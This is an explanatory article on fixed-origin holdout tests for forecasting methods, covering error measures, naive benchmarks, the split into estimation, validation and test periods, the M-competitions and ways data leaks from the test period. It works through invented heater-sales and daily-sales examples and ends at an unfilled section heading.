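# Fixed-origin holdout tests for multi-step forecasts

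## What is a fixed-origin holdout test?

A fixed-origin holdout test measures a forecasting method's accuracy on existing data. The tester hides the most recent part of a record of past values and forecasts all of it from the date where the visible data end. The differences between the forecasts and the hidden values show how far off the method would have been if someone had relied on it at that date. Businesses run these tests on sales and demand before they choose a method for planning stock or staff, and researchers have used them to compare methods since at least the 1950s.

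The test uses a time series, which is a sequence of values of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a product's monthly sales. The forecast origin, T, is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. A forecast for h periods after the origin has lead time h, and the horizon, H, is the furthest lead time the user needs. A shop that keeps monthly records and places orders twice a year needs H = 6. It therefore needs a multi-step forecast, with six values for lead times 1 to 6, all made from the same origin. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) instead uses h for the length of the whole forecast period.

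The forecast error at lead time h is the actual value minus the forecast:

e(h) = y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h)

where y is the series and ŷ the forecast. Two averages condense the errors into one figure. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores their signs, and the mean squared error (MSE) squares them first:

MAE = [ |e(1)| + |e(2)| + … + |e(H)| ] / H

MSE = [ e(1)² + e(2)² + … + e(H)² ] / H

The MAE is in the same units as the series, so an MAE of 7 on monthly sales means an average miss of 7 items. The MSE gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 20 adds as much to it as four misses of 10.

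Forecasters usually judge a method's error by comparing it with the error of a naive forecast. The plain version repeats the last observed value at every lead time. If the series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock with a mean of zero, no method can do better on average, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. The seasonal version repeats the value from one season earlier, so next January's forecast is last January's figure. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* justifies it similarly for series in which each value equals the one a season before plus noise. These simple forecasts can be hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) cites a 1984 comparison by Schnaars, in which the naive forecast was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods at forecasting 98 annual series of consumer product sales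 five years ahead.

### Why the fit to past data is a poor guide

Most forecasting methods have parameters, which the forecaster sets so that the method reproduces past data as closely as possible. The errors left over from this fitting are called residuals. In the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos advise against using residuals to measure forecast accuracy, because only data that played no part in the fitting can show how a model performs on new data. A flexible enough model can fit random variation in past data very closely without forecasting any better.

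Another limitation of residuals, which matters more for forecasts several periods ahead, is that they are normally one-step errors. Each compares a past value with the value the method gives from the data up to the period before. In a random walk, the value at T+h equals the value at T plus h shocks, so the error of the naive forecast at lead time h is the sum of those shocks. If the shocks are independent and each has variance σ², the expected squared error is hσ², which is six times as large at six steps as at one. The one-step residuals estimate only σ².

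Real series do not all behave like this, so a forecaster cannot simply multiply the one-step figure by h and skip the test. Hyndman's course slides, *Forecasting in R*, show the MSE of the naive forecast for annual oil production in Saudi Arabia rising from 2,356 at one year ahead to 32,986 at ten years, a fourteenfold increase, whereas a random walk would give a tenfold one. Armstrong reproduces results that Theil published in 1966 for an input-output model, which derives each industry's output from the demand of the others. Between one year and eight years ahead, the root mean square error (the square root of the MSE) rose from 4.0 to 11.0 for agriculture, forestry and fishing, and from 10.4 to 48.2 for basic metals. The model lost accuracy at quite different rates in the two industries, and a user could not have predicted those rates from the one-year errors.

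Armstrong also gathered evidence on whether a better fit to past data identifies the better forecasting method. Ferber (1956) fitted seven models of total US savings to the years 1923 to 1940, forecast 1947 to 1949, and found only a small relationship between fit and accuracy. Elliott and Baier (1979) explained past changes in interest rates almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of past variation a model accounts for) as high as .996, yet their models did worse than the naive forecast one month ahead. In the largest comparison, Pant and Starbuck (1990) tested 13 methods on 1,001 series. The correlation between the methods' rankings by fit and by accuracy was .49 one period ahead, but only .2 six periods ahead. Fit is therefore some guide to accuracy, and a model that explains none of the past is unlikely to be useful, but fit is a weaker guide at the longer lead times that multi-step forecasts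 cover.

### A test on 24 months of demand

Suppose that a shop sells portable heaters and has two calendar years of monthly sales. The figures are invented.

| Month | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 152 | 158 |
| February | 145 | 149 |
| March | 133 | 139 |
| April | 118 | 126 |
| May | 107 | 112 |
| June | 100 | 106 |
| July | 102 | 109 |
| August | 109 | 113 |
| September | 121 | 130 |
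| October | 134 | 139 |
| November | 147 | 158 |
| December | 155 | 163 |

The shop withholds the last six months of data, July to December of year 2, so the origin is June of year 2, the 18th month, and H is 6. The naive forecast repeats June's value of 106 for all six months. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the July to December values from year 1. Neither uses data from after June of year 2.

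| Lead time | Month | Actual | Naive forecast | Error | Seasonal naive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July | 109 | 106 | 3 | 102 | 7 |
| 2 | August | 113 | 106 | 7 | 109 | 4 |
| 3 | September | 130 | 106 | 24 | 121 | 9 |
| 4 | October | 139 | 106 | 33 | 134 | 5 |
| 5 | November | 158 | 106 | 52 | 147 | 11 |
| 6 | December | 163 | 106 | 57 | 155 | 8 |
| MAE | | | | 29.3 | | 7.3 |
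| MSE | | | | 1,279 | | 59 |

The seasonal naive forecast has a quarter of the naive forecast's MAE and less than a twentieth of its MSE. These averages don't show how the errors change with lead time, though. The plain naive forecast was closer one month ahead, and it fell behind only as the lead time grew and sales climbed towards winter. A shop that reorders every month would care mostly about the top row, but that row covers only one July, which is little evidence. *One-step forecasts on test data*, from the same textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, explains that an average over a test block combines errors with different variances, since the variance usually rises with lead time.

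The naive forecast has 17 one-step residuals in the 18 visible months, with a mean absolute size of 9.5. Its test MAE was 29.3, three times as much. The difference comes entirely from using June's figure as the forecast for all six months from July to December. Overfitting cannot explain it, because the naive forecast has no parameters to fit. Sales did not become more erratic after June either, since fresh one-month forecasts made at the end of each month from June to November would again have missed by 9.5 on average. The seasonal naive forecast uses the figure from twelve months earlier at every one of these lead times, so there is no reason to expect its accuracy to decay between July and December. Its test MAE of 7.3 is much closer to its MAE of 5.8 on the six visible months where it can be computed.

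The choice of reference also matters. A paper proposing a method with an MAE of 15 could report that it halved the error of the naive forecast, even though it had twice the error of copying last year's sales. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize the use of non-seasonal benchmarks for long-range forecasts of seasonal series in papers at leading machine learning venues.

### What the result refers to

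The figure of 7.3 is the measured error of one procedure (repeating last year's value) from one origin, T, over one half-year. It is now the end of December, and the shop has to order for January to June. Its decision depends on the error it should expect from the same procedure starting at the new origin, T+6. To use 7.3 as an estimate of that error, the shop must assume that the coming half-year will be about as hard to forecast as the last one.

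The heater data show how much a result can depend on that assumption. If the shop had started the plain naive forecast from October of year 1, when sales were 134, its MAE over the next six months would have been 14.3, half its MAE from June. The same method would have done better because October is midway up the seasonal climb, so sales over those six months rose above the starting value and then fell back below it.

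Unusual events can distort the result in the same way, with less warning. The R Project documentation for greybox, a package of forecasting tools, describes how an outlier or a lasting shift in level can let a poor model beat a more appropriate one when the comparison happens only once. Forecast Pro, a forecasting software company, similarly objects that a test from a single origin gives one error per lead time and a "snapshot" of performance, which might look quite different from a date just before or after a dramatic event. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of conditional predictive ability*, argue that the usual statistical tests for comparing forecasts do not necessarily help someone decide which of two methods will do better in future. Their objection also applies to more elaborate designs than the heater test, so adding origins does not by itself resolve it.

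Two designs are in common use. In fixed-origin evaluation, the tester forecasts lead times 1 to H from a single origin, so each method gets one error at each lead time, as in the heater example. In rolling-origin evaluation, the origin moves forward through the withheld data and the tester makes new forecasts from each position. This yields several errors for most lead times, although Armstrong cautions that they are not independent.

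### Where the practice came from

By the 1950s, economists were fitting models to one period and scoring them on a later one, as in Ferber's savings study. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* traces the systematic comparison of many methods on many series to David Reid's doctoral work at the University of Nottingham in 1969. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger built on that work in a 1974 study of 106 series. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared more methods on 111 series and reported that simple methods performed well against the complex ones statisticians favoured.

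The statisticians who discussed that paper at the Royal Statistical Society criticized it. Maurice Priestley held that a method's performance depends on the model the series obeys and on the analyst's ability to identify it. Chris Chatfield suspected that the analysts had lacked the skill to use the sophisticated methods properly. A holdout test run by one team can't easily rule out this problem, because the same people choose the methods, apply them and score the forecasts.

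Makridakis and Hibon answered with the M-Competition, published in 1982, which used 1,001 series and let others submit forecasts. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count it as the first time series forecasting competition because in earlier studies the researchers supplied every method themselves. The competition used a fixed-origin holdout test, in which the organisers held back the last 6 to 18 observations of each series, depending on the type of data, and scored forecasts made from the last point before them. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, count 21 methods.

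The results largely confirmed the 1979 paper. *M1 competition*, a summary from the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center (MOFC), adds that a method's accuracy depends on the length of the horizon and that the ranking of methods changes with the error measure. The finding about error measures contributed to a long argument about the MSE. Everette Gardner, a US Navy supply officer who wrote one of the commentaries in Armstrong and Lusk's collection, defended the MSE because large errors can be disastrous in production planning, where capacity is fixed in the short run. Armstrong later rejected it for comparisons across series, since a few series with large numbers can decide the outcome. He cited an analysis in which Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate in the competition, a result that Chatfield traced to large errors in five of the 1,001 series. Armstrong's objection about scale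 does not apply to a single series, such as the heater sales, and Gardner's argument still holds there.

Some critics objected to withholding data because the events had already occurred when the forecasters made their forecasts. Makridakis therefore had forecasters in the next competition, M2, make their forecasts before the events. Its findings were similar, which Armstrong took as support for withholding data, at least for methods that extrapolate a series from its own past.

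Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, observed that researchers had paid attention to which series they selected and how they measured error, but had not formally analysed the choices involved in running the test, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. For example, two teams could report different errors for the same method on the same data because one had used a single origin and the other several.

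Tashman's review in the *International Journal of Forecasting* covered where to split the series, whether to keep the origin fixed or roll it, and whether to use one test period or more. For rolling designs, it also covered whether to update the model with new observations without refitting it or recalibrate it by fitting the parameters again, and whether the fitting data should grow or keep a constant length. For a single series, he concluded that rolling origins, recalibration and multiple test periods make a test more efficient and reliable. For competitions, he wanted precisely described groups of series, similar within each group and different between groups, so that readers could tell which results applied to their own data.

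Tashman also checked the forecasting software available at the time and found that few programs carried out such tests adequately. General statistical packages and spreadsheet add-ins were the worst. Forecast Pro now offers both designs, under the names static and rolling-base evaluation, and the R package greybox can run a rolling-origin test on almost any forecasting function.

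## How is a series divided into estimation, validation and test periods?

The heater shop divided its series once, into 18 months it could see and six it withheld. *Holdout Sets* (2010), a blog post from the statistical software company SAS, describes the same kind of split for 48 months of demand, with the latest 12 withheld. If the result is good enough, the forecaster then refits the model on all 48 months to forecast the future. Two blocks are enough for someone who has already chosen a method and only wants to know how large its errors are. Most forecasters also want to use the data to choose a method, which requires a third block between the other two.

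The forecaster fits the parameters of every candidate model on the first block, the estimation period. The forecaster then compares the candidates' forecasts with actual values in the second block, the validation period, and picks a model. The last block, the test period, is used once, to measure the chosen model's error. For example, a company might have 60 monthly sales figures, from January 2021 to December 2025, and need forecasts for the next 12 months (H = 12).

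| Step | Fit on | Forecast origin | Months forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit all candidates, compare their errors, choose one | January 2021 to December 2023 (months 1–36) | December 2023 | January to December 2024 (months 37–48) |
| 2. Refit the chosen model and measure its error once | January 2021 to December 2024 (months 1–48) | December 2024 | January to December 2025 (months 49–60) |
| 3. Refit the chosen model for live use | January 2021 to December 2025 (months 1–60) | December 2025 | January to December 2026 |

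Each row covers lead times 1 to 12, the ones the company needs. If the company skipped the refit in step 2 and forecast 2025 from December 2023, it would be testing lead times 13 to 24 instead. If it updated the model with the 2024 figures but kept the old parameters, the lead times would be right, but the parameters would be a year more out of date than those of the model it will use for 2026.

*Model Selection*, a set of university slides on machine learning, uses the same order of work and suggests giving 60% of the data to the first block and 20% to each of the others. For 60 months, that comes to 36, 12 and 12. The method in the slides shuffles the data before dividing them, but the blocks of a time series have to stay in calendar order, because shuffling would scatter months from 2025 across the estimation period.

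When the company refits, it keeps the type of model and its settings and lets only the parameters change. Methods that use the validation block during training need extra care. Many neural networks, for example, are trained until their validation error stops falling. In step 2 the 2024 data are part of the fitting data, so the company can't use them to decide when to stop. It has to record how many rounds of training the network needed in step 1 and reuse that number.

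### Why the winning validation error is too low

Suppose that the company compares ten models on 2024 and that all ten are equally good, each with an MAE of 10 units if one could average over many years. In a single year, luck pushes the measured MAE up or down. Let it vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, following a normal distribution, independently for each model. The company might then see these invented figures:

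| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation MAE | 9.3 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 8.4 |

The company picks D. If it had only two blocks it would now report an error of 7.1, although D is no better than the others and will miss by 10 on average next year. The draw in the table is quite typical. The lowest of ten independent normal values lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected MAE of the winner is

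10 − 1.54 × 2 = 6.9

The gap widens with the number of candidates. With two equally good models the winner's MAE averages 8.9, and with fifty it averages 5.5.

Choosing D did no harm here, because any of the ten would have served as well. But a company that relied on the 7.1 and held enough spare stock to cover forecast errors of 7 units would run short more often than it planned. D's error in 2025 played no part in the choice, so it has an expected value of 10. It is still one noisy figure, with a standard deviation of 2, but it is as likely to be too high as too low.

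Real models are rarely independent. When ten models forecast the same 12 months, the same surprises affect all of them, so their errors rise and fall together. This shared luck changes every model's error by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, the part specific to each model has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.75) = 1 instead of 2, and the winner's MAE averages 8.5. The bias also shrinks when one candidate is much better than the rest, because it would win regardless of luck. The company usually doesn't know these correlations or the true differences between its models, so it can't simply add a correction to the 7.1 and uses the test block instead.

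Software can label a validation error as a holdout error. According to SAS's *Assessing the Accuracy of the Models*, the company's forecasting software compares models on a "holdout region" of recent data, which is analogous to the validation region in machine learning, and uses the results to choose among them. The selected model's holdout error is therefore a validation error, with the bias just described. Chatfield's list of unfair ways to improve forecasts, which *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* reproduces, includes picking the model that best forecasts the test set and then reporting its error on that set, which is the same mistake made by hand.

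### What the test error describes

By the end of step 3 the company has fitted model D three times, on 36, 48 and 60 months of data. The test error comes from the second version, which the company then discards. The company uses the third version to forecast 2026, but that version has no test error because no unseen data remain to test it on. In 2023 Hyndman asked on his blog, *Hyndsight*, whether a forecaster who uses a training/test split is choosing a specific model or a model class.

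A forecaster that refits is a procedure for producing a model, not a specific model with specific parameter values. *ARIMA vs ETS*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's OTexts textbook, gives an example. It compares ARIMA models, which predict a value from earlier values and earlier errors, with exponential smoothing (ETS) models, which give older data less and less weight. The code compares two R functions, each of which searches its own family for a suitable model every time it receives data. The ARIMA function may choose a different ARIMA model as the forecast origin moves, so the final error measures the performance of the function rather than of any one fitted model.

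The company's test error is the error of a procedure, such as "fit model D to all the data up to the origin and forecast 12 months". The procedure can also include the choice of model. In December 2025 the company could repeat the selection with 2025 as the new validation year, and might choose model G. The 2025 test error would still be a useful measurement of the rule "choose the best of ten on the latest 12 months, then refit", but it would provide little evidence about G's own accuracy.

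Both readings depend on the refit changing the model only modestly. The company can check this by comparing the parameters from the 48-month and 60-month fits. If the estimated trend doubles when the 2025 data are added, the live model will probably behave rather differently from the one that was tested.

### Choosing with one window, several windows or none

A single validation year gives the company one error per lead time, and 2024 may have been an odd year. To find out how much the validation scheme matters, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, ran a large experiment on 3,111 real series, most of them daily series with at least 500 observations from the M4 competition. On the first 70% of each series they used ten different schemes to choose among 50 machine learning models, which were variants of 11 algorithms. They then scored the chosen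 models on the last 30%. For each choice they computed how much worse it was than the best of the 50 on those data, using the root mean square error (RMSE):

loss = 100 × (RMSE of chosen model − RMSE of best model) / RMSE of best model

The table gives the results for five of the schemes. All five work inside the first 70% of the series.

| Scheme | Found the best model | Average loss, all series | Average loss, series under 1,000 observations |
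|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout: fit on the first 70%, compare on the rest | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |
| Repeated holdout: ten random origins, each followed by a short test window | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Growing window: forecast each block after fitting on all earlier ones | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked cross-validation: leave out each of ten blocks in turn, fit on the other nine | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
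| Shuffled cross-validation: the same, with observations assigned to the ten groups at random | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |

A random pick would find the best of the 50 models 2% of the time. Even the best scheme missed it nine times out of ten, but usually lost less than half a percent in accuracy by doing so. This would be expected if several models were nearly as good as the best, much like models A to J. The single holdout's average loss was about twice that of the better schemes, and Cerqueira and colleagues advise against using it to choose models unless the series is long.

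The company's series is far shorter than any in the experiment. Its validation year has 12 values, while the shortest series in the main group left about 105 for a single holdout, so the company's choice is probably noisier than the table suggests. The experiment also used only one-step forecasts, each made with the actual values just before it, so the results don't show which scheme leads to the best choice for lead times of up to a year.

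In the table, shuffled cross-validation chose models almost as well as the best schemes, even though it ignores the order of the data and fits models on observations from after the ones they forecast. An earlier study of 174 series by Cerqueira and others found it the worst scheme for estimating the size of a model's error. The two findings are compatible, because a validation scheme only has to rank the models correctly. If it underestimated every model's error by two units, the company would still choose the right model, but a test error that was two units too small would mislead anyone who relied on it.

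The company could forecast 12 months ahead from December 2022, June 2023 and December 2023, then average each model's errors across these three validation windows so that one odd year would count for less. However, the first window leaves only 24 months for fitting, barely enough to learn a yearly pattern. The windows also overlap, so they contain less information than three separate years would.

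A forecaster can also do without a validation block and compare models by an information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and charges for each parameter. The best known is Akaike's:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters the forecaster estimates, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. The forecaster chooses the model with the lowest score. For short series, forecasters usually prefer a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1), where n is the number of observations. With 48 months of data, this term is 0.5 for a model with three parameters and 20.4 for one with 17, about as many as exponential smoothing needs for a trend and a monthly seasonal pattern. The company could fit all its candidates on months 1 to 48, choose by AICc and go directly to the test period.

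This saves a year of data but limits which models can be compared. According to OTexts, AICc can rank models within the ARIMA family or within the ETS family, but not across the two, because they compute the likelihood differently. Many machine learning methods have no likelihood or no meaningful count of parameters, and AICc needs both. The ARIMA and ETS likelihoods are also built from one-step errors, which can be a poor guide to errors a year ahead. However, *On the Disagreement of Forecasting Model Selection Criteria* (2023), which used M4 competition data, reports that simple measures of fit to past data can select forecasting models effectively, especially when they focus on the most recent observations.

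All these schemes pick one model for the whole horizon. Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding Simulation*, proposed choosing a method separately for each lead time, based on accuracy on data outside the fitting period. One method might then forecast next month and another the same month next year. On 111 series from the M-Competition, his approach beat the competition's best method by a large margin. Choosing by lead time suits multi-step forecasts because the better method can change with the lead time, as it did in the heater test.

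Choosing a method for each lead time also means making more choices with less data for each. With one validation window, the company would base each choice on a single error per method. For the heaters, it would have picked the plain naive forecast for one month ahead, because that forecast had a small error in July. But heater sales hardly change between June and July. Over the six months before the origin, the naive forecast missed by an average of 9.2 one month ahead, against 5.8 for the seasonal naive. A forecaster who wants a separate method for each lead time therefore needs errors from several origins.

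### The blocks in the M5 competition

The M5 competition, held in 2020 on the data science platform Kaggle, applied the three-way split to daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten US stores, supplied by Walmart. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how the organisers divided the 1,969 days. All forecasts had a horizon of 28 days.

| Block | Days | Dates |
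|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1–1,913 | 29 January 2011 to 24 April 2016 |
| Validation | 1,914–1,941 | 25 April to 22 May 2016 |
| Test | 1,942–1,969 | 23 May to 19 June 2016 |

Until the end of May 2020, teams could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day for the validation block and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released the actual sales for that block so teams could refit their models on all 1,941 days and forecast the test block, this time without a leaderboard. Each team had to choose one final submission. If it didn't, the system used the one with the best validation score.

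Many teams chose the wrong submission as their final one. Of the 5,507 teams, 415 beat the strongest of the organisers' benchmarks, an exponential smoothing method. If every team had chosen its most accurate submission, 672 would have beaten it. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to misleading validation scores, and the two periods did differ, since the validation weeks contained Orthodox Easter and Mother's Day, while the test weeks contained Memorial Day and the NBA finals. The figure of 672 somewhat overstates what better selection could have achieved, because it uses test errors to pick each team's best submission, and some of those will have been best by luck, like model D. More than half of the teams, 2,939, submitted nothing after May, so their forecasts could not have used the four weeks of sales that the organisers released in June.

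Teams were free to ignore the leaderboard and build validation blocks of their own from earlier data, and the leading ones did.

| Place | Entrant | Validation data | Lower error than the benchmark by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YeonJun Im | last four 28-day windows | 22.4% |
| 2 | Matthias Anderer | last four 28-day windows | 21.3% |
| 3 | Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | last fourteen 28-day windows | 20.2% |
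| 4 | Masanori Miyahara | last five 28-day windows | 20.1% |
| 5 | Alan Lahoud | random sample of 500 days | 20.1% |

The last four windows, counted back from day 1,941, begin on day 1,830 and cover 16 weeks. Jeon and Seong's fourteen windows span 392 days, so they include every season. Im looked at both the mean and the standard deviation of the errors across windows. His recursive models, which use their own forecasts for the first days as inputs for later ones, had lower errors on average than his non-recursive models but were less stable, so he averaged the two kinds. He could not have seen the difference in stability with a single window. Miyahara trained a separate model for each of the four weeks ahead, a coarser version of Makridakis's 1990 idea.

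The organisers conclude that good validation was critical and report that the vast majority of the top 50 used at least the last four windows. But they obtained descriptions of only 17 of those 50 methods, and they know very little about how the thousands of less successful teams validated theirs. Using four windows may have been just as common lower in the ranking. Lahoud's result also makes the conclusion less clear, since he came fifth using days drawn at random, and his score matched Miyahara's to three decimal places.

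## How does withholding the last block keep future data out of the forecast?

A forecaster who tests a method on old data already has the answers on file, so the test means something only if those answers play no part in the forecasts. The rule is that the forecast of y(T+h) may depend only on information available at T, for every h from 1 to H. Hewamalage and colleagues write the forecast as a function:

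ŷ(T+h) = g(X(T), θ)

Here g is the model, θ are its parameters, and X(T) is everything the forecaster could have known at the origin. X(T) contains the series and any other variables up to T, plus future values that were already certain, such as the dates of public holidays. The rule also covers g and θ, because using later data to fit the parameters or choose the model brings those data into the forecast. Any breach of the rule is called leakage.

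A tester can check part of this mechanically. The forecasts should not depend on the actual values after T, so the tester can overwrite the last block with random numbers, rerun the whole program with the same random seed, and compare the two sets of forecasts. Any difference means there is a leak. Identical forecasts indicate that the program didn't use the block, but people may have looked at it before they chose the model, and a correct split doesn't prevent some other leaks.

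A single origin makes the rule easy to follow because all H forecasts share one X(T), which ends on one date. The tester can cut the file at T and give the forecaster only the first part. The ten-day-ahead forecast then cannot use day nine, which is hidden along with day ten. A rolling origin needs more care because days move from the test data to the training data each time the origin moves forward. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that outsiders often have to trust that the software handles this correctly.

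The organiser of a competition can keep the block secret, and Hewamalage and colleagues give this as a reason why competitions usually have a fixed origin. Entrants in the M5 could not feed the last 28 days of sales into their models because they didn't have them. A company that tests its own methods has no such protection, because the withheld block sits in the same database as the rest of the series and one careless line of code can feed it into a model.

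### A 28-day forecast from day 1,000

Suppose a shop has daily sales for 1,028 days and needs forecasts for 28 days ahead. It sets T = 1,000 and H = 28, so the test block runs from day 1,001 to day 1,028. Its model predicts each day's sales from earlier sales, called lags. The one-day lag is the previous day's sales, and the seven-day lag is the sales from a week earlier.

| Day to forecast | Lead time | One-day lag | Seven-day lag | 28-day lag |
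|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | day 1,000 | day 994 | day 973 |
| 1,002 | 2 | day 1,001 (unavailable) | day 995 | day 974 |
| 1,007 | 7 | day 1,006 (unavailable) | day 1,000 | day 979 |
| 1,008 | 8 | day 1,007 (unavailable) | day 1,001 (unavailable) | day 980 |
| 1,028 | 28 | day 1,027 (unavailable) | day 1,021 (unavailable) | day 1,000 |

The one-day lag is unavailable from day 1,002 on. In general, a lag of k days is available only for lead times up to k, so the 28-day lag is the shortest one available for the whole horizon.

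This rule is easy to break by accident. Forecasting programs often build a table with one row per day and a column for each lag, then cut the table at day 1,000. The row for day 1,002 still holds the actual sales of day 1,001 in its one-day lag column, even though day 1,001 is in the withheld block. The program runs without an error and produces one-day-ahead forecasts, which the shop reports as forecasts for up to 28 days ahead. In the heater example, this mistake would have cut the MAE of the naive forecast from 29.3 to 9.5. On a random walk, where the expected squared error at lead time h is hσ², the true average over 28 lead times is 14.5σ², but the leaky test would give about σ². Other inputs that summarise recent days, such as the average of the past week, have the same problem.

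Forecasters have two standard ways to forecast day 1,028 without the missing values. The recursive method fits one model that forecasts one day ahead and applies it 28 times. It forecasts day 1,001 from actual sales, then uses that forecast in place of the actual figure when it forecasts day 1,002, and so on. If the model takes 56 days of sales as inputs, the forecast for day 1,028 needs days 972 to 1,027. The first 29 are actual sales and the other 27 are the model's own forecasts. The rule holds because each of those forecasts depends only on data up to day 1,000. The program breaks the rule if it uses the actual sales of day 1,001 at the second step, which can easily happen when they are in the same file as the earlier sales.

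The direct method fits a separate model for each lead time. The model for h = 28 relates the sales on a given day to the 56 days of sales that ended 28 days earlier, so it uses no value from the gap. The rule does limit the data for fitting. Each training example must have a known answer, and the last known sales figure is for day 1,000, so the last training input for h = 28 ends on day 972. This leaves 917 training examples, compared with 944 for the model one day ahead. Sales from days 973 to 1,000 serve as answers during fitting, and the model first uses them as inputs when it makes the real forecast.

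The recursive and direct methods both satisfy the rule, but they can give different forecasts. Suppose sales on day 1,000 are 50 units above average, and each following day's gap is 90% of the previous day's. The correct forecast for day 1,028 is then 50 × 0.9²⁸ = 2.6 units above average. If the recursive method estimates the daily figure as 92%, it forecasts 4.8 units because the small error compounds over 28 days. The direct method avoids this compounding by estimating the 28-day figure itself, but it has fewer examples, and they overlap heavily.

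Many neural networks produce all 28 forecasts at once. Their training examples are windows of 84 consecutive days, with 56 days of inputs and 28 days of answers. The last window the shop may use for training covers days 917 to 1,000, and the test forecast uses the window from day 945 to day 1,028. The 27 windows between them end after day 1,000, so the shop has to discard them. If it left them in, the network would train on 378 answers from the test block, including the sales of day 1,001 in all 27 windows.

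If the record continued to day 1,083 or beyond, 83 windows would contain days from both sides of the boundary. One is the test forecast, and the other 82 must stay out of training. Some of those 82 have inputs from before the boundary but all of their answers after it.

### Steps taken before the split

Most of the other mistakes happen when the forecaster processes the whole series before dividing it. These mistakes don't affect all models equally, since a flexible model can exploit leaked information that a simple one ignores. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage in 17 scientific fields, which found that leakage can reverse the conclusion about which model is best.

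The most obvious mistake is to split the data at random. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks, notes that a random split lets the training set include information that nobody would have had when making the test predictions. In a time series, the model can then estimate a hidden day from the days on either side, so the task becomes filling gaps instead of forecasting. On a random walk, the average of the day before and the day after has an expected squared error of σ²/2, which is 29 times smaller than the 14.5σ² that a 28-day test without this leak would give.

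Random splitting does more damage if the forecaster has already cut the series into windows. Neighbouring windows in the shop's data start one day apart, so they share 83 of their 84 days. If the shop assigns a random 20% of its windows to the test set, about 96% of the test windows will have at least one neighbour in the training set. *ST-GAT* avoids the overlap by using windows that don't share any observations. That works with long records of network traffic, but the shop's 1,000 days would give it only 11 windows. The shop would lose far fewer windows by splitting by date and discarding the 27 at the boundary.

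Scaling the data can also leak. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) states the general rule for biomedical data that every step that learns from the data must exclude the observations used to measure performance. Suppose the shop's best day up to T had 180 sales and the test block contains a day with 240. The shop uses a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so it divides sales by their maximum. If it uses the maximum of the first 1,000 days, as the rule requires, the network can never forecast more than 180. If it uses the maximum of the whole series, the network can forecast up to 240, because the scaling includes the future peak. Dividing by the mean leaks much less here. If average sales were 100 a day up to T and 140 a day afterwards, the mean of the whole series would be 101.1, only 1.1 above the mean up to T.

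Smoothing can give away the answers exactly. A centred seven-day average, S, replaces each day's sales with the mean of that day, the three days before and the three days after. The average for day 1,000 therefore contains the sales of days 1,001 to 1,003. The difference between two consecutive averages is

S(t) − S(t−1) = [ y(t+3) − y(t−4) ] / 7

and rearranging it gives

y(t+3) = y(t−4) + 7 × [ S(t) − S(t−1) ]

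A linear model with smoothed and raw sales as inputs can learn this formula and forecast the first three days of the test without error. On a real day 1,000, the shop could not compute the average, because three of its seven values would not exist yet.

Decomposition is a more elaborate form of smoothing. It separates a series into components, such as a slow trend and several faster oscillations, and the forecaster predicts each one and adds up the predictions. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), on electricity demand, explains that the components come from convolutions, or weighted averages of neighbouring values, so decomposing the whole series mixes future values into past ones. Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proves this for one widely used method, the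 empirical wavelet transform. The mistake is common. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 works that decompose all the data before dividing the components into training and test sets. It also reports Wang and Wu's observation that adding a single new value significantly changes the components for earlier dates.

The remedy is to decompose only the data up to the origin, and to do so again for every origin. *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes how hydrologists arrived at this in stages while forecasting water levels. An early correction decomposed the estimation period once and then added later days one at a time. It did well in the estimation period but poorly afterwards, probably because the training inputs still contained information from later in that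 period, which the model learned to rely on but would not have at the origin. No test data leaked, so the test correctly showed a poor result.

A later version rebuilt the inputs day by day throughout but still took the values to forecast from a decomposition of the whole series. Zhang and colleagues removed this remaining hindsight by rebuilding those values day by day as well, and compared the two versions on daily water levels at three stations in China. They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the mean of the data. The efficiency rose at the three stations by 6.4%, 28.8% and 7.0% with one decomposition method, and by 3.2%, 3.1% and 1.1% with another.

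### Inputs that nobody knew at the time

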